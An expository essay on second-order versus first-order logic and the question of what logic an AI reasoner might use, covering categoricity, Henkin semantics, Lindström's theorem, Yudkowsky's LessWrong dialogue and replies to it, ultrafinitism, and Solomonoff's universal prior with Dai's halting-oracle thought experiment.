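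Whether every complete theory with finitely many axioms is categorical depends on the axioms of set theory. In *On the categoricity of complete second order theories*, Saarinen, Väänänen and Woodin (2024) assume projective determinacy, a principle about infinite games that follows from large cardinal axioms, and show that every such theory with a countable model is categorical. The proof uses determinacy to define a countable model, M, of the theory, so "this universe is isomorphic to M" can be written as a second-order sentence. The sentence is true in M, and the theory is complete, so it is true in every model of the theory. The paper also shows that large cardinal axioms do not settle the question without the restriction to countable models, because forcing, the standard method for extending models of set theory, can always produce a counterexample.

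For infinite lists of axioms, projective determinacy gives a different answer. It implies that a program can generate a complete list of second-order axioms with as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers. Each model is built from an infinite pattern of zeros and ones, together with all the patterns computationally equivalent to it. Determinacy ensures that each second-order sentence has the same truth value in all the models built from sufficiently complex patterns. For each sentence, the program generates an axiom stating that the sentence is true if and only if it is true in those models. An agent with finite code could therefore hold axioms that settle every second-order sentence about its universe without determining which universe it is.

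### What Henkin semantics restores and what it loses

A Henkin model is a structure together with a chosen collection of subsets, relations and functions that the second-order quantifiers range over. The collection must satisfy the comprehension axioms and usually also axioms of choice. A sentence that is true in every Henkin model is also true in every full one, since full models are a special case. The converse fails, so fewer sentences are valid under Henkin semantics. By Henkin's completeness theorem, a proof system can prove all of them.

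Under Henkin semantics, compactness follows from completeness, as in first-order logic, so the second-order theory of unending time is no longer categorical. If we add the name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ s(0) and so on, the enlarged theory has a Henkin model in which c names a nonstandard time. The induction axiom is true there because the model's collection of sets leaves out the set of ordinary moments, which would be a counterexample.

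This also explains why the argument against complete proof systems does not apply to Henkin semantics. There, A has nonstandard models, and for some true sentences S, A → S is false in one of them. For example, if a machine searches for a contradiction in the second-order axioms for arithmetic, some Henkin model contains a nonstandard time at which the machine halts.

### The translation into first-order logic

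Second-order logic under Henkin semantics is equivalent to a theory in many-sorted first-order logic, which is first-order logic with separate variables for different sorts of object. To translate sentences about the lamp universe, we treat moments as one sort and sets of moments as another. We also add a relation E, where E(x, X) means that the moment x belongs to the set X. The second-order induction axiom becomes

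∀X [ ( E(0, X) ∧ ∀x ( E(x, X) → E(s(x), X) ) ) → ∀x E(x, X) ].

The only change is that X(x) has become E(x, X), where X now ranges over objects of the second sort. The comprehension axioms and an extensionality axiom, by which sets with the same members are identical, make these objects behave like sets. Relations and functions get their own sorts in the same way.

We can turn a Henkin model into a many-sorted structure by using its collection of subsets as the objects of the second sort. We can turn a many-sorted structure in which the axioms are true into a Henkin model by replacing each object a of the second sort with the set of moments x for which E(x, a) holds. The same sentences are true in both. We can also replace the sorts with ordinary predicates such as "is a moment" and "is a set".

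Väänänen cautions that Henkin semantics reduces second-order logic to a particular first-order theory, not to plain first-order logic. He compares this theory, whose comprehension axioms guarantee a great deal of complicated structure, with Peano arithmetic and ZFC.

### Second-order arithmetic and set theory

A more expressive language does not necessarily come with axioms that prove more, but second-order arithmetic (Z₂) does prove more than Peano arithmetic. Z₂ has variables for numbers and for sets of numbers, and its axioms include induction and comprehension. It proves, for example, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore that a machine searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never halts. Most of calculus can also be proved in Z₂, often with only a small part of the comprehension axioms.

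ZFC is a first-order theory, but it proves more than Z₂. It proves that Z₂ is consistent by showing that the whole numbers and their subsets form a model of Z₂. Väänänen also gives Borel determinacy as an example from ordinary mathematics. This theorem is about games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever. If the set of winning sequences belongs to a broad class called the Borel sets, one of the players has a winning strategy. The theorem can be stated in the language of Z₂ and proved in ZFC, but it cannot be proved in Z₂.

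ZFC proves more than Z₂ because it has stronger axioms about which sets exist. These include the power set axiom, which collects all the subsets of any set into a new set, and the replacement axioms. Second-order logic has no counterpart to these axioms, so each larger structure requires a further assumption about the size of the domain. An agent that needs to prove as much as possible about its universe would therefore do better with ZFC than with Z₂, even if its designers stated its goal in second-order terms.

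### Lindström's theorem

In 1969 the Swedish logician Per Lindström proved a theorem that leaves few options for a language that describes unending time exactly and keeps the useful properties of first-order logic. Suppose a logic can express everything first-order logic can and meets some mild conditions, such as allowing negation. If it also satisfies compactness and the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which guarantees a countable model, it can express nothing that first-order logic cannot. A second version of Lindström's theorem replaces compactness with the requirement that a program can list the valid sentences.

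A logic can express more than first-order logic if it gives up one of these properties. For example, adding the quantifier "there are uncountably many" to first-order logic gives a logic that still has a complete proof system and is compact for countable vocabularies. The downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem fails, because a sentence can now require an uncountable domain. But this logic still can't rule out nonstandard times, because the compactness argument still applies.

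If moments are ordered, adding the quantifier "there are finitely many" lets us exclude nonstandard times with the sentence "every moment has finitely many earlier moments". Combining the same condition with the basic axioms for arithmetic gives a single sentence whose only model is the whole numbers. That sentence can replace A in the argument at the start of this section, so the logic with this quantifier has no complete proof system either. The same is true of any language with a sentence that singles out the whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

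The continuum hypothesis is a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that truth in the logic with "finitely many" is absolute, meaning that it does not vary between standard models of set theory, whereas second-order truth does. The table compares four options.

| Language | Complete proof system | Compactness | Can single out unending discrete time | Validity can depend on the continuum hypothesis |
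|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second-order logic, Henkin semantics | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First-order logic with "finitely many" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second-order logic, full semantics | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A designer who only wants to exclude nonstandard times can therefore avoid depending on the continuum hypothesis, but still loses a complete proof system. Describing the real line up to isomorphism requires a stronger logic, because the logic with "finitely many" still satisfies the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem.

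### Is it logic or set theory?

In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". One version of the complaint is that logic should not depend on the existence of any particular kind of thing, but second-order quantifiers appear to range over sets or properties.

George Boolos answered in the 1980s that we can read many second-order quantifiers as plurals. His best-known example is "there are some critics who admire only one another", which has no first-order equivalent that uses only predicates for critics and admiration. The encyclopedia article *Second-Order Logic* paraphrases it this way: there are some critics such that, if one of them admires anyone, that person is someone else and is also one of them. The sentence refers to critics without asserting that a set of those critics also exists. This reading covers quantifiers over properties,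 but quantifiers over relations need something more, such as objects that stand for ordered pairs.

Turner describes another reply, which draws on the philosopher Arthur Prior. If "Fido is brown" commits us to Fido's existence but not to an object called brownness, it is unclear why the more general "Fido is some way" should commit us to such an object. The axioms of second-order logic are also true in a domain with one object, so they do not require the vast universe of sets that ZFC describes.

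These replies do not deal with CH2, which is valid exactly when a disputed claim of set theory is true. The overgeneration argument, usually traced to John Etchemendy's work in 1990, concludes that second-order logic counts too many sentences as logical truths. Florio and Incurvati base it on two requirements:

- **Dialectical neutrality:** logic should be able to act as a neutral arbiter in disputes about other subjects. Suppose two mathematicians accept ZFC but disagree about the continuum hypothesis. ZFC proves that the hypothesis is true exactly when CH2 is valid, so they cannot agree on which second-order sentences are valid without settling their dispute.
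- **Informational neutrality:** logic alone should not supply new information. ZFC does not contain the answer to the continuum hypothesis, but ZFC together with the fact that CH2 is valid implies that the hypothesis is true.

First-order logic also depends on mathematics to some extent. The first-order sentence "if s takes different objects to different objects, then every object is a value of s" is true in every finite structure, so it fails to be valid only because infinite structures exist. The philosopher Charles Parsons therefore regards this dependence as a matter of degree. The existence of infinite sets is much less controversial than the continuum hypothesis or its negation.

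Stewart Shapiro, the leading defender of second-order logic, would give up the neutrality requirement. In *Foundations without Foundationalism* (1991), he argues that mathematics does not need a foundation in first-order set theory. Mathematicians use second-order ideas freely. For example, they state induction for all properties, not only those a formula defines. He sees no sharp boundary between logic and mathematics.

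Florio and Incurvati defend second-order logic without giving up its neutrality. They define validity by quantifying directly over properties and relations instead of over structures made of sets. On this definition, they show that ZFC, with the rules of second-order logic added but its own axioms unchanged, does not prove that CH2 is valid exactly when the continuum hypothesis is true. The equivalence is provable again if the set-theoretic axioms are also made second-order. But those axioms already have either the continuum hypothesis or its negation as a semantic consequence, so they leave no room for a neutral dispute between people who accept them and agree on the logic.

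This defence may justify calling second-order logic "logic", but it does not help anyone find out whether CH2 is valid. That difficulty matters more for an agent that has to reason with such sentences.

### Internal categoricity

A related worry is that categoricity proofs are circular. They show that the second-order axioms have only one model if the quantifiers range over every subset. We usually explain "every subset" using set theory, but first-order set theory has many models. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* describes the problem as justifying the uniqueness of arithmetic by appealing to the uniqueness of a much more complex structure.

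Internal categoricity avoids talk of models. Write A(N, s, 0) for the statement that the objects in N, with the function s and the starting point 0, satisfy the second-order axioms for the whole numbers. The theory is internally categorical if the ordinary axioms of second-order logic prove

( A(N, s, 0) ∧ A(N′, s′, 0′) ) → there is an isomorphism between (N, s, 0) and (N′, s′, 0′).

They do prove it. Dedekind's argument uses the smallest relation that pairs the starting points and respects the two functions. A formula defines that relation, so a comprehension axiom guarantees it exists. Väänänen and Tong Wang showed in 2015 that the standard second-order axioms for the real numbers are internally categorical too.

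The proof is a finite string of symbols that a computer can check, and it does not mention full semantics. By Henkin's completeness theorem, its conclusion is true in every Henkin model, including full ones, so internal categoricity implies ordinary categoricity. Väänänen considers internal categoricity more convincing because it is a stronger result that depends on fewer assumptions.

The isomorphism theorem still does not exclude nonstandard time, because it only compares copies of the whole numbers inside the same Henkin model. It is therefore true both in a model that contains only standard copies and in one that contains only nonstandard copies.

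Nor does internal categoricity make more sentences of arithmetic provable. For every sentence S of arithmetic, second-order logic proves

"S is true in every copy of the whole numbers, or S is false in every copy".

Because the copies are isomorphic, S is either true in all of them or false in all of them. But if the axioms leave S open, they don't prove which. One such S is the statement that a machine searching for a contradiction in those axioms never halts. Button and Walsh apply the same reasoning to second-order set theory, where it doesn't show whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

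*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) questions whether internal categoricity can refute pluralism about arithmetic, the view that there is more than one equally legitimate version of it. The paper points out that proving two copies of Peano arithmetic isomorphic requires a background theory of arithmetic that governs both copies and can code the isomorphism. A pluralist can accept the proof within each background theory and still hold that there are several such theories.

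Internal categoricity is therefore a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a reasoner can prove that its descriptions of the whole numbers agree without first explaining what "every subset" means. It is a weaker answer to Quine. The proof relies on comprehension axioms, which state that certain sets or properties exist, and two reasoners who share all these axioms could still have different structures in mind.

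## Why have some researchers wanted an AI to think about the physical world in second-order terms?

First-order set theory proves more than second-order arithmetic does, and its logic has a complete proof system, so mathematicians have good reasons to prefer it. Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy*, a dialogue between a defender of second-order logic and a sceptic, tries to answer those reasons with physics. The defender gives up on persuading set theorists and asks how the choice of logic would affect what an AI does in the actual universe. Readers took the defender's position to be Yudkowsky's own.

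The defender of second-order logic argues that we expect certain machines never to halt, that one axiom is a simpler hypothesis than infinitely many, and that time and space seem to have features only second-order logic can describe. The defender adds that these points may be a clue to which mathematical universes exist.

### Expecting a machine never to halt

In some models of Peano arithmetic, a machine that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction halts at a nonstandard time. A defender of second-order logic doesn't expect to see this happen, however long he watches, and concludes that he believes physical time contains only standard moments. A sceptic answers that first-order set theory also implies that the machine never halts. But the defender doesn't expect a machine that searches set theory for a contradiction to halt either. He suspects the sceptic of picking whichever theory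 excludes nonstandard times, which means assuming from the start that only standard times exist.

The sceptic suggests that the universe may run out of usable energy, in which case time is bounded and a first-order theory can describe it exactly. The defender replies that nobody knows this for certain, and he wouldn't want to build an AI that assumed it. Creatures in an endless universe, such as Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), would presumably have the same debate.

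Watching the machine can't settle the matter, because Peano arithmetic proves, for each ordinary step, that the machine has not halted by then. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore predicts every observation correctly and only fails to prove that the machine never halts. Commenters on the dialogue debated whether "this machine never halts" is a prediction at all, since no one can observe a machine running forever. One suggested treating it as shorthand for infinitely many testable predictions (that the machine doesn't halt after one step, after two steps, and so on), each of which Peano arithmetic proves.

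Another commenter asked what evidence could convince anyone that our time is nonstandard. If a computer printed a proof that 0 = 1, we would first suspect a bug and then an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic, and so would someone living at a nonstandard time. A commenter called Qiaochu described how evidence could mislead in the other direction. If our universe is a simulation, its operators could make every machine that searches for contradictions fail after a trillion steps, and we would learn nothing about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

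Second-order logic also doesn't supply the missing generalisation in every case, since its standard axioms and rules leave open whether a machine searching them for a contradiction ever halts. The defender expects that machine to run forever because he trusts his axioms. Someone who trusts first-order set theory can add "set theory is consistent" as an axiom and have the same expectation. So the argument is good evidence that our beliefs about time go beyond any fixed list of axioms, and that we are ready to extend the list, but it gives no reason to think that second-order notation would make an AI ready to do the same.

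### One axiom or infinitely many

First-order theories of time need a separate induction axiom for every formula. The defender doubts that such a list specified our universe, because all those axioms would be very unlikely to be true without a common reason. He also thinks a mind that worked natively in first-order logic would miss the connection between the axioms and want separate evidence for each.

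Suppose, for example, that a learner treats the induction axioms as independent facts and gives each a probability of 0.99. The probability that the first thousand are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the list grows. Suppose another learner gives a probability of 0.001 to the single axiom "every property that holds at the first moment, and always passes to the next, holds at every moment". For this learner, the probability that all the axioms on the list are true is at least 0.001, however long the list is, because the single axiom implies all of them.

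The sceptic replies that we could easily adjust the learner to accept infinite lists. A short program can print the induction axiom for each formula in turn, and the learner can treat that program as one hypothesis. One commenter proposed measuring a theory's complexity by the smallest machine that recognises its axioms. By that measure, the infinite list of induction axioms is only slightly more complex than the single second-order axiom. Another commenter pointed out that von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory, a first-order theory of sets and larger collections called classes, states induction as a single axiom.

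The second-order axiom also depends on an infinite list of other axioms. Applying it to a formula requires the comprehension axiom for that formula, and the usual proof systems include one for each formula. Second-order logicians count these axioms as part of logic rather than as hypotheses about time, so an agent can specify them only once and use them in every theory it considers. The many-sorted first-order version of the theory has the same advantage.

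The defender's point about a common reason is more persuasive when an agent's language grows. Suppose an agent learns its theory of time before it has the word "lit", so its induction axioms cover only the old vocabulary. If it then adds the word and learns that a lamp is off at the first moment and does not change from one moment to the next, it cannot yet conclude that the lamp is always off. An agent that accepted induction for all properties would draw that conclusion at once. A designer could get the same result in first-order logic by giving the agent a standing rule to accept induction for every formula in any language it comes to use.

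### Connected time and continuous space

The defender believes that every moment is a finite number of steps from the start, that there is no last moment, and that space is continuous. No first-order theory describes these features exactly. For example, such a theory also allows lines with vast numbers of extra points. The sceptic asks how anyone could tell the difference, since a first-order schema already covers everything we observe if space looks continuous wherever we can describe a place to cut it.

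The sceptic is right that no series of measurements can distinguish the countable model of the real line from the full one. A measurement of position places a point between two fractions, and both models have points between any two fractions. Physicists also don't know whether space is continuous at the smallest scales.

A commenter suggested that the defender should have claimed only that we can refer to such a universe, not that we live in one. The commenter was not convinced that time matches the standard whole numbers, or even that it never loops back on itself, but was fairly happy to say that we can describe standard time as a possibility. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for designing an agent, because an agent that might live in a universe with unending standard time needs some way to represent that hypothesis, even if it turns out to be false.

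Another commenter objected that describing space by quantifying over "all" subsets of the real line assumes a set theory without specifying which one. Physicists might not want the usual one, because its axiom of choice implies that some sets of points have no meaningful length or volume. Robert Solovay showed that, if a certain large cardinal axiom is consistent, so is a set theory with a weaker form of choice in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. Under full semantics, one of these accounts is correct, and a designer who writes "every subset" adopts it without knowing which it is.

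### A clue to which universes exist

The defender's last argument is the most speculative, and he admits he is unsure what it shows. If someone picked first-order theories at random, it would be a strange coincidence to end up in a universe described by an infinite schema that looks like a first-order approximation of one short second-order axiom. He takes this as a possible hint that Tegmark's multiverse of mathematical structures consists of universes that run on cause and effect and have short second-order descriptions.

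A simpler explanation for the coincidence is that logicians derived the first-order schema from the second-order axiom. Dedekind was already using the axiom in 1888, and logicians later obtained the schema by restricting it to formulas. And if a short program generates the schema, a universe that satisfies it is not especially improbable, so this argument fails along with the argument from simplicity.

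Two commenters disagreed about how to apply simplicity here. One argued that, since standard and nonstandard times have led to the same observations so far, the simplest hypothesis is that we live in some model of the axioms, without specifying which. The other thought the standard model deserved more weight than any particular nonstandard one because it was simpler, but was not sure it deserved more than all the nonstandard models together. The answer depends on how a prior distributes probability among a theory's models, which the logic alone does not determine.

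### How first-order set theory imitates second-order beliefs

The sceptic's best reply is that "second-order logic is how first-order set theory feels from the inside", meaning that an agent using first-order set theory would already hold the beliefs the defender wants. An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that every consistent first-order theory has a model that is a set. It can also prove that its own whole numbers form the initial part of every model of Peano arithmetic, so it regards any other kind of model as having extra numbers. It believes that its power sets leave nothing out. If it is also given the axiom that the moments of physical time match the whole numbers, it will expect to experience only standard times.

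The defender of second-order logic can object that ZFC, if it is consistent, has models whose "whole numbers" are nonstandard, and that everything the agent believes about its numbers is also true in those models. But a similar objection applies to the defender's own claim to live in the universe that really does have all the subsets. The sceptic answers that anyone would claim this, whichever universe they lived in.

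The defender proposes that an AI should act as if physics contains only the smallest possible set of numbers, relative to a true mathematical universe that the AI knows it cannot fully describe. When the sceptic asks how to make an AI reason like this, the defender says he is still working on it and concedes that he would not be too surprised if the finished version looked like belief in first-order set theory. He would still call that a moral victory, because the AI would be assuming a background of the largest possible power sets and the smallest possible set of numbers, which first-order logic is not supposed to be able to express. He adds that even if no mind can properly express such things, physics may not have the same limits.

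After this concession, the two speakers still disagree about what the AI's beliefs would mean, but no longer about any behaviour that either can specify.

### Replies from other readers

One commenter, writing as a mathematician specialising in logic and foundations, thought much of the argument was unnecessary and summarised the issue in six points. The first four cover the trade-off between the two logics and add that everything the supporters of second-order logic prove is also correct by their critics' standards. The fifth is that the best physical theories need real infinities, but only finitely many applications of the power set operation, and second-order logic can handle that many. The sixth is that finitism would cripple theoretical physics, because its results are too cumbersome to restate as facts about whole numbers and computations.

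One commenter objected to the fifth point for a reason that concerns an AI's values more than its physics. If enormous sets exist as mathematical objects, some may contain intelligent beings who simulate our universe and act on what they observe. Our actions would then affect what happens in those sets. The commenter did not know whether this is so or how much anyone should care, but wanted an AI to be able to consider the question whatever mathematical language its builders chose. This is an argument for an expressive language, but not necessarily a second-order one, since ZFC is first-order and can describe larger sets than any covered by the usual second-order theory of the whole numbers.

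In a different reply, collected in *All of Johnicholas's Comments + Replies*, Johnicholas treated the choice of logic as unimportant and argued that when two logics can each encode the other, asking which one a machine "really" uses is hair-splitting. An engineer might build a first-order reasoning program, add a preprocessor that translates many-sorted sentences into its language, and later merge the two for speed. The result would be a many-sorted reasoner with no clear point at which it became one.

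Abram Demski answered Johnicholas that an encoding does not preserve every property of a logic. In plain first-order logic, we cannot prove anything substantial about a predicate without assuming something about it, and sentences with no predicates in common are logically independent. In the many-sorted version, statements about sets all use the membership relation, so this independence no longer holds. Demski later granted part of the point and turned to comparing the many-sorted theory, with its extra axioms, to plain first-order logic. He thought the many-sorted theory was better, but both are first-order theories, and the comparison does not involve full semantics.

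Other readers thought the debate had confused the language an AI thinks in with the language that best describes the world. Engineers might choose a logic for its speed or its ability to cope with errors, which would not be evidence about physics. One commenter wanted the AI to remain sceptical of its own way of reasoning, and to be able to weigh evidence that the universe has a second-order structure even if it thinks in first-order logic. Another commenter recommended the most expressive logic available, so that the AI could state as many rival hypotheses as possible. The first replied that expressiveness has drawbacks, and that an AI might waste effort on meaningless sentences.

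This distinction affects what each of the defender's arguments can show. The argument comparing one axiom with many is about how an agent learns, so it is relevant to the language of thought. The claims that time is connected and space is continuous are about the world, and an agent can represent them in an internal language that its designers chose for other reasons.

### The ultrafinitist doubt

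Qiaochu also wanted both speakers to take ultrafinitism more seriously, because an AI designer should be cautious about such assumptions. Ordinary finitists reject completed infinite collections but accept every whole number. Ultrafinitists doubt that sufficiently large finite numbers exist, or that statements about them are meaningful. An ultrafinitist would therefore doubt the defender's claim that "every moment has a next moment", and choosing between first-order and second-order induction would not resolve that doubt.

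Commenters discussed a story in which someone asks the ultrafinitist Alexander Yesenin-Volpin whether larger and larger powers of 2 are real. One commenter explained that he counted up to each number before answering, so he would be silent for a very long time if asked about 2⁵⁰. This way, he avoids naming a largest number, to which a critic could add one.

One critic's objection used the example of a 1.5-terabyte hard drive, which holds about 10¹³ bits and so has about 2 to the power of 10¹³ possible contents. The critic asked which of these do not exist. No one could go through them all, but anyone could pick one with 10¹³ coin flips and check it, and it would be odd if choosing it made it exist.

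*The Unreasonable Soundness of Mathematics*, a contribution to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, raises a difficulty closer to the machine that never halts. For any number N within practical reach, an ultrafinitist can state that no positive whole numbers A and B below N satisfy A² = 2B². The ultrafinitist cannot assert this for all N in the usual sense, which leaves it a mystery why the equation stays insoluble as N grows. Similarly, an ultrafinitist can confirm at each step that a machine is still running, but has no general statement to explain why it keeps running.

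Another reader proposed that an AI may need only a bounded guarantee, such as a proof that its algorithms work for some enormous number of steps. Critics replied that no computable rule gives a bound after which every machine still running will run forever. They are right that a bounded check can't generally establish that a machine will never halt, but the proposal could still work in practice, because a designer might be satisfied with safety for longer than the universe will last. The bounded guarantee is inadequate only for an agent that may live in a universe where time is endless, or that cares about all of endless time.

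Ultrafinitism is still far from a usable alternative. *A Very Short History of Ultrafinitism* (2011) notes that model theory lets classical mathematicians understand intuitionism, a less radical rejection of classical reasoning, without adopting it, and expresses hope that something similar can be done for ultrafinitism. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane brought experts together in April 2025 to explore the subject, but ultrafinitists still need to agree on what they are talking about. Their doubt about infinity is a reason to let an AI consider the possibility that time is bounded, but it doesn't justify building that assumption in.

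### Landsburg's criticism

In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky had used second-order logic more ambitiously, to explain what number words mean. An imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers asks what they are. Each answer also fits some unwanted structure, such as a loop or an extra chain, until second-order induction rules them all out. Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms make the word "number" refer to numbers in the first place, rather than being assumptions about objects we already had in mind. Theorems about numbers then apply to any physical process that obeys the axioms, such as putting apples in a bowl, where two apples and two more make four. They don't apply to clouds, because two clouds can merge into one.

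The economist Steven Landsburg replied in *Accounting for Numbers* that this gets things backwards. Second-order logic under full semantics has no complete proof system, so we cannot find all the consequences of the induction axiom from the form of the sentences alone, and must already understand what "every property" means. Landsburg concludes that in second-order logic "meaning comes first", so Yudkowsky cannot use consequence to explain meaning. Landsburg adds that proving the axioms have only one model requires a good deal of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers in terms of sets, which people began to study thousands of years after numbers.

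The logician Stephen Simpson had made a similar complaint in *second-order logic is a myth*, arguing that an absolute standard semantics makes sense only to someone who already believes that infinite sets exist, that their power sets are meaningful, and that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. Another participant in the same discussion replied on the realist's behalf that second-order arithmetic really has only one model, and that this is more than a theorem of set theory. Anyone who accepts realism about sets can give this reply, but it assumes what Simpson questioned.

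One defender on LessWrong accepted that the account is not self-contained, but pointed out that Gödel's theorems rule out a self-contained account of reasoning anyway. The induction axiom is still useful. Suppose someone uses elaborate mathematics to define a set that contains 0, contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, and contains x only if there are twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) greater than x. Anyone who accepts that this set exists must also accept that there are infinitely many twin primes. If someone objects that the set covers only the "small" whole numbers, the axiom shows that they mean something else by "whole number".

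A critic answered that first-order set theory supports the same inference, and that the uncertainty about which subsets exist returns when one studies what the second-order axioms mean. The defender of the axiom agreed, but said that no alternative removes the uncertainty either. Both are right, and the results on internal categoricity have the same strengths and limits.

In *Concerning 1st and 2nd order "logic"* (2016), Harvey Friedman partly defends second-order logic by observing that first-order semantics also appears to rely on the notion of an arbitrary set, because it refers to every possible structure. But a first-order logician who is uneasy about this can talk about proofs instead, since the completeness theorem guarantees that a sentence is provable exactly when it is true in every structure. Second-order logic under full semantics has no such theorem, so its defenders can't replace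 talk of structures with talk of proofs in the same way.

Some LessWrong readers were willing to drop meaning. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to Johnicholas, suggested that semantics is an informal aid to human understanding, and that intelligence does not need it to design things or make decisions. This view may be adequate for an agent's reasoning, which consists of operations on symbols, but it is less satisfactory for the agent's goals. A designer who wants a lamp to stay off forever cares about the lamp, and a proof that it stays off is valuable only because of what the proof means.

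Landsburg's criticism therefore refutes the claim that axioms alone can give "number" its meaning, but not the weaker claim that someone who already understands "every property" can use it to say exactly which structure they mean. An AI's designer may have this understanding, but typing ∀X into a program does not transfer it. The program contains proof rules, and those rules also hold in Henkin models with nonstandard times.

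### Which arguments need full semantics?

The reasoning benefits that defenders of second-order logic hope for include learning induction as one hypothesis, extending it to new vocabulary, and proving that more machines run forever. These benefits all come from strong axioms about which sets or properties exist, and a rich first-order theory can have the same axioms. Shipman (2015), in *Second-order logic and neo-logicism*, argues that accepting full semantics brings no new mathematics unless stronger rules of proof come with it. In general, accepting full semantics alone lets us say only that either X or its negation is a logical truth, not which one.

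Full semantics better explains what a designer's words refer to. If a universe's utility depends on whether a certain machine ever halts, a first-order description may leave that utility undetermined, whereas full semantics makes it definite. This advantage depends on the assumption that "every subset" has a definite meaning, which neither Yudkowsky nor his commenters found a way to establish.

The examples about time don't need full second-order logic, because the quantifier "there are finitely many" is enough to exclude nonstandard moments. Of the defender's examples, only continuous space requires quantifying over arbitrary sets of points, and physicists don't yet know whether space is continuous.

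Demski thought the important difference might lie in probabilities. In his exchange with Johnicholas, he accepted that a learner that prefers short first-order theories could learn the many-sorted version of second-order logic. But he argued that such a learner would still not assign sensible probabilities to statements its axioms neither prove nor disprove, such as the claim that a particular machine will never halt.

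## Can a prior over all possible universes be written in second-order logic?

The best-known general prior over universes is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It covers every universe that a computer program can generate. Dai, Yudkowsky and Demski debated whether anyone could extend it to every universe that a sentence can describe.

### The universal prior

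Take a computer that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program p, with a length of ℓ(p) bits, comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The universal prior M gives a string of data x the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, except those that just add bits to a shorter such program. If a 100-bit program prints zeros forever, a string of a million zeros has a probability of at least 2^(−100). Most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves, so their probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). As data arrive, the agent drops the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts with the rest.

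The prior depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant factor, because one computer can run another's programs after reading an interpreter. Commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* pointed out that this factor can be arbitrarily large. A computer could be designed to have very short codes for whatever we find complicated.

Suppose a lamp is on at moment n exactly when the nth program eventually halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. No program can therefore generate the lamp's history, so the universal prior does not include the hypothesis that the lamp records which programs halt. The prior gives every finite stretch of the history a positive probability, because some program lists those bits, but it gives the whole infinite history a probability of zero.

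### The alien black box

In July 2005, Dai illustrated the problem with a story. Aliens contact Earth and say that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour, and give us a free sample. Nobody is allowed to look inside, but the sample passes every test our scientists can devise. People are ready to spend their savings on these boxes. An AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale, because its universal prior assigns halting boxes a probability of zero. It concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

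Dai concludes that the universal prior does not fully capture how people learn from experience, because it rules out uncomputable physics whatever the evidence and people would not. A prior based on a stronger computer would have the same problem. If that computer could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, the prior would give zero probability to a box that solved the halting problem for the stronger computer.

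The story exaggerates the AI's mistake. Scientists can confirm an answer only by running a program until it halts or by proving that it never will. A short program that searches for such runs and proofs would also produce every confirmed answer. The universal prior ignores running time, so the AI would consider the box more likely to be a very fast theorem prover than a lucky coin.

The AI could also make good use of the box. One commenter on *Open Problems* described a strategy for predicting when programs will halt, in which the AI asks the aliens, expects the programs they call non-halting to keep running, and gives the others a small chance of halting at each step. The universal prior includes this strategy because it is computable, and would come to rely on it if it worked. But the AI cannot believe that the box is right about every program, including those that no proof settles.

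### Weighting descriptions instead of programs

Dai had already proposed fixing this by replacing programs with descriptions in a formal set theory. In an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the probability of whatever it describes. Dai later proposed the same method for a second-order theory.

Suppose the alphabet has 64 symbols and a 50-symbol formula describes a box that answers "yes" exactly when a program halts. The formula contributes 64^(−50), or 2^(−300), to the prior weight of this halting hypothesis. If the box answered by tossing a coin, k correct answers would have probability 2^(−k), so the halting hypothesis becomes more probable than the coin hypothesis after about 300 correct answers, or twelve and a half days at one question per hour. The theorem-prover hypothesis also fits these answers, but it has to include the prover's axioms, so it may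 well have a longer description and less initial weight.

There are 64^l strings of length l, each with weight 64^-l, so if all of them counted, each length would add 1 and the total would be infinite. This is usually solved by using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. For example, the binary codes 0, 10 and 110 have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These add up to 7/8, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. We also have to leave out strings that describe nothing, such as contradictory axioms, but in second-order logic no program can reliably identify them.

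Another commenter tested the proposal with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". Dai answered that this description adds to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false. Under full semantics the hypothesis is either true or false, so the prior has definite values, but nobody knows how to find them.

The uncertainty hardly matters in this example, because 0 and 1 both have much shorter descriptions that account for most of their probability, but it can matter a great deal in others. The usual axioms allow the size of the continuum to be ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ or any later size in this series. The description "the whole number m for which the continuum has size ℵₘ, or 0 if there is none" is short, so it gives a substantial probability to one number, which could be 0, 1 or a number with a trillion random-looking digits.

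Dai compared this with the P = NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It may be impossible to prove either answer, but an agent still has to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm. Dai hoped that a general method for handling mathematical uncertainty would cover both cases.

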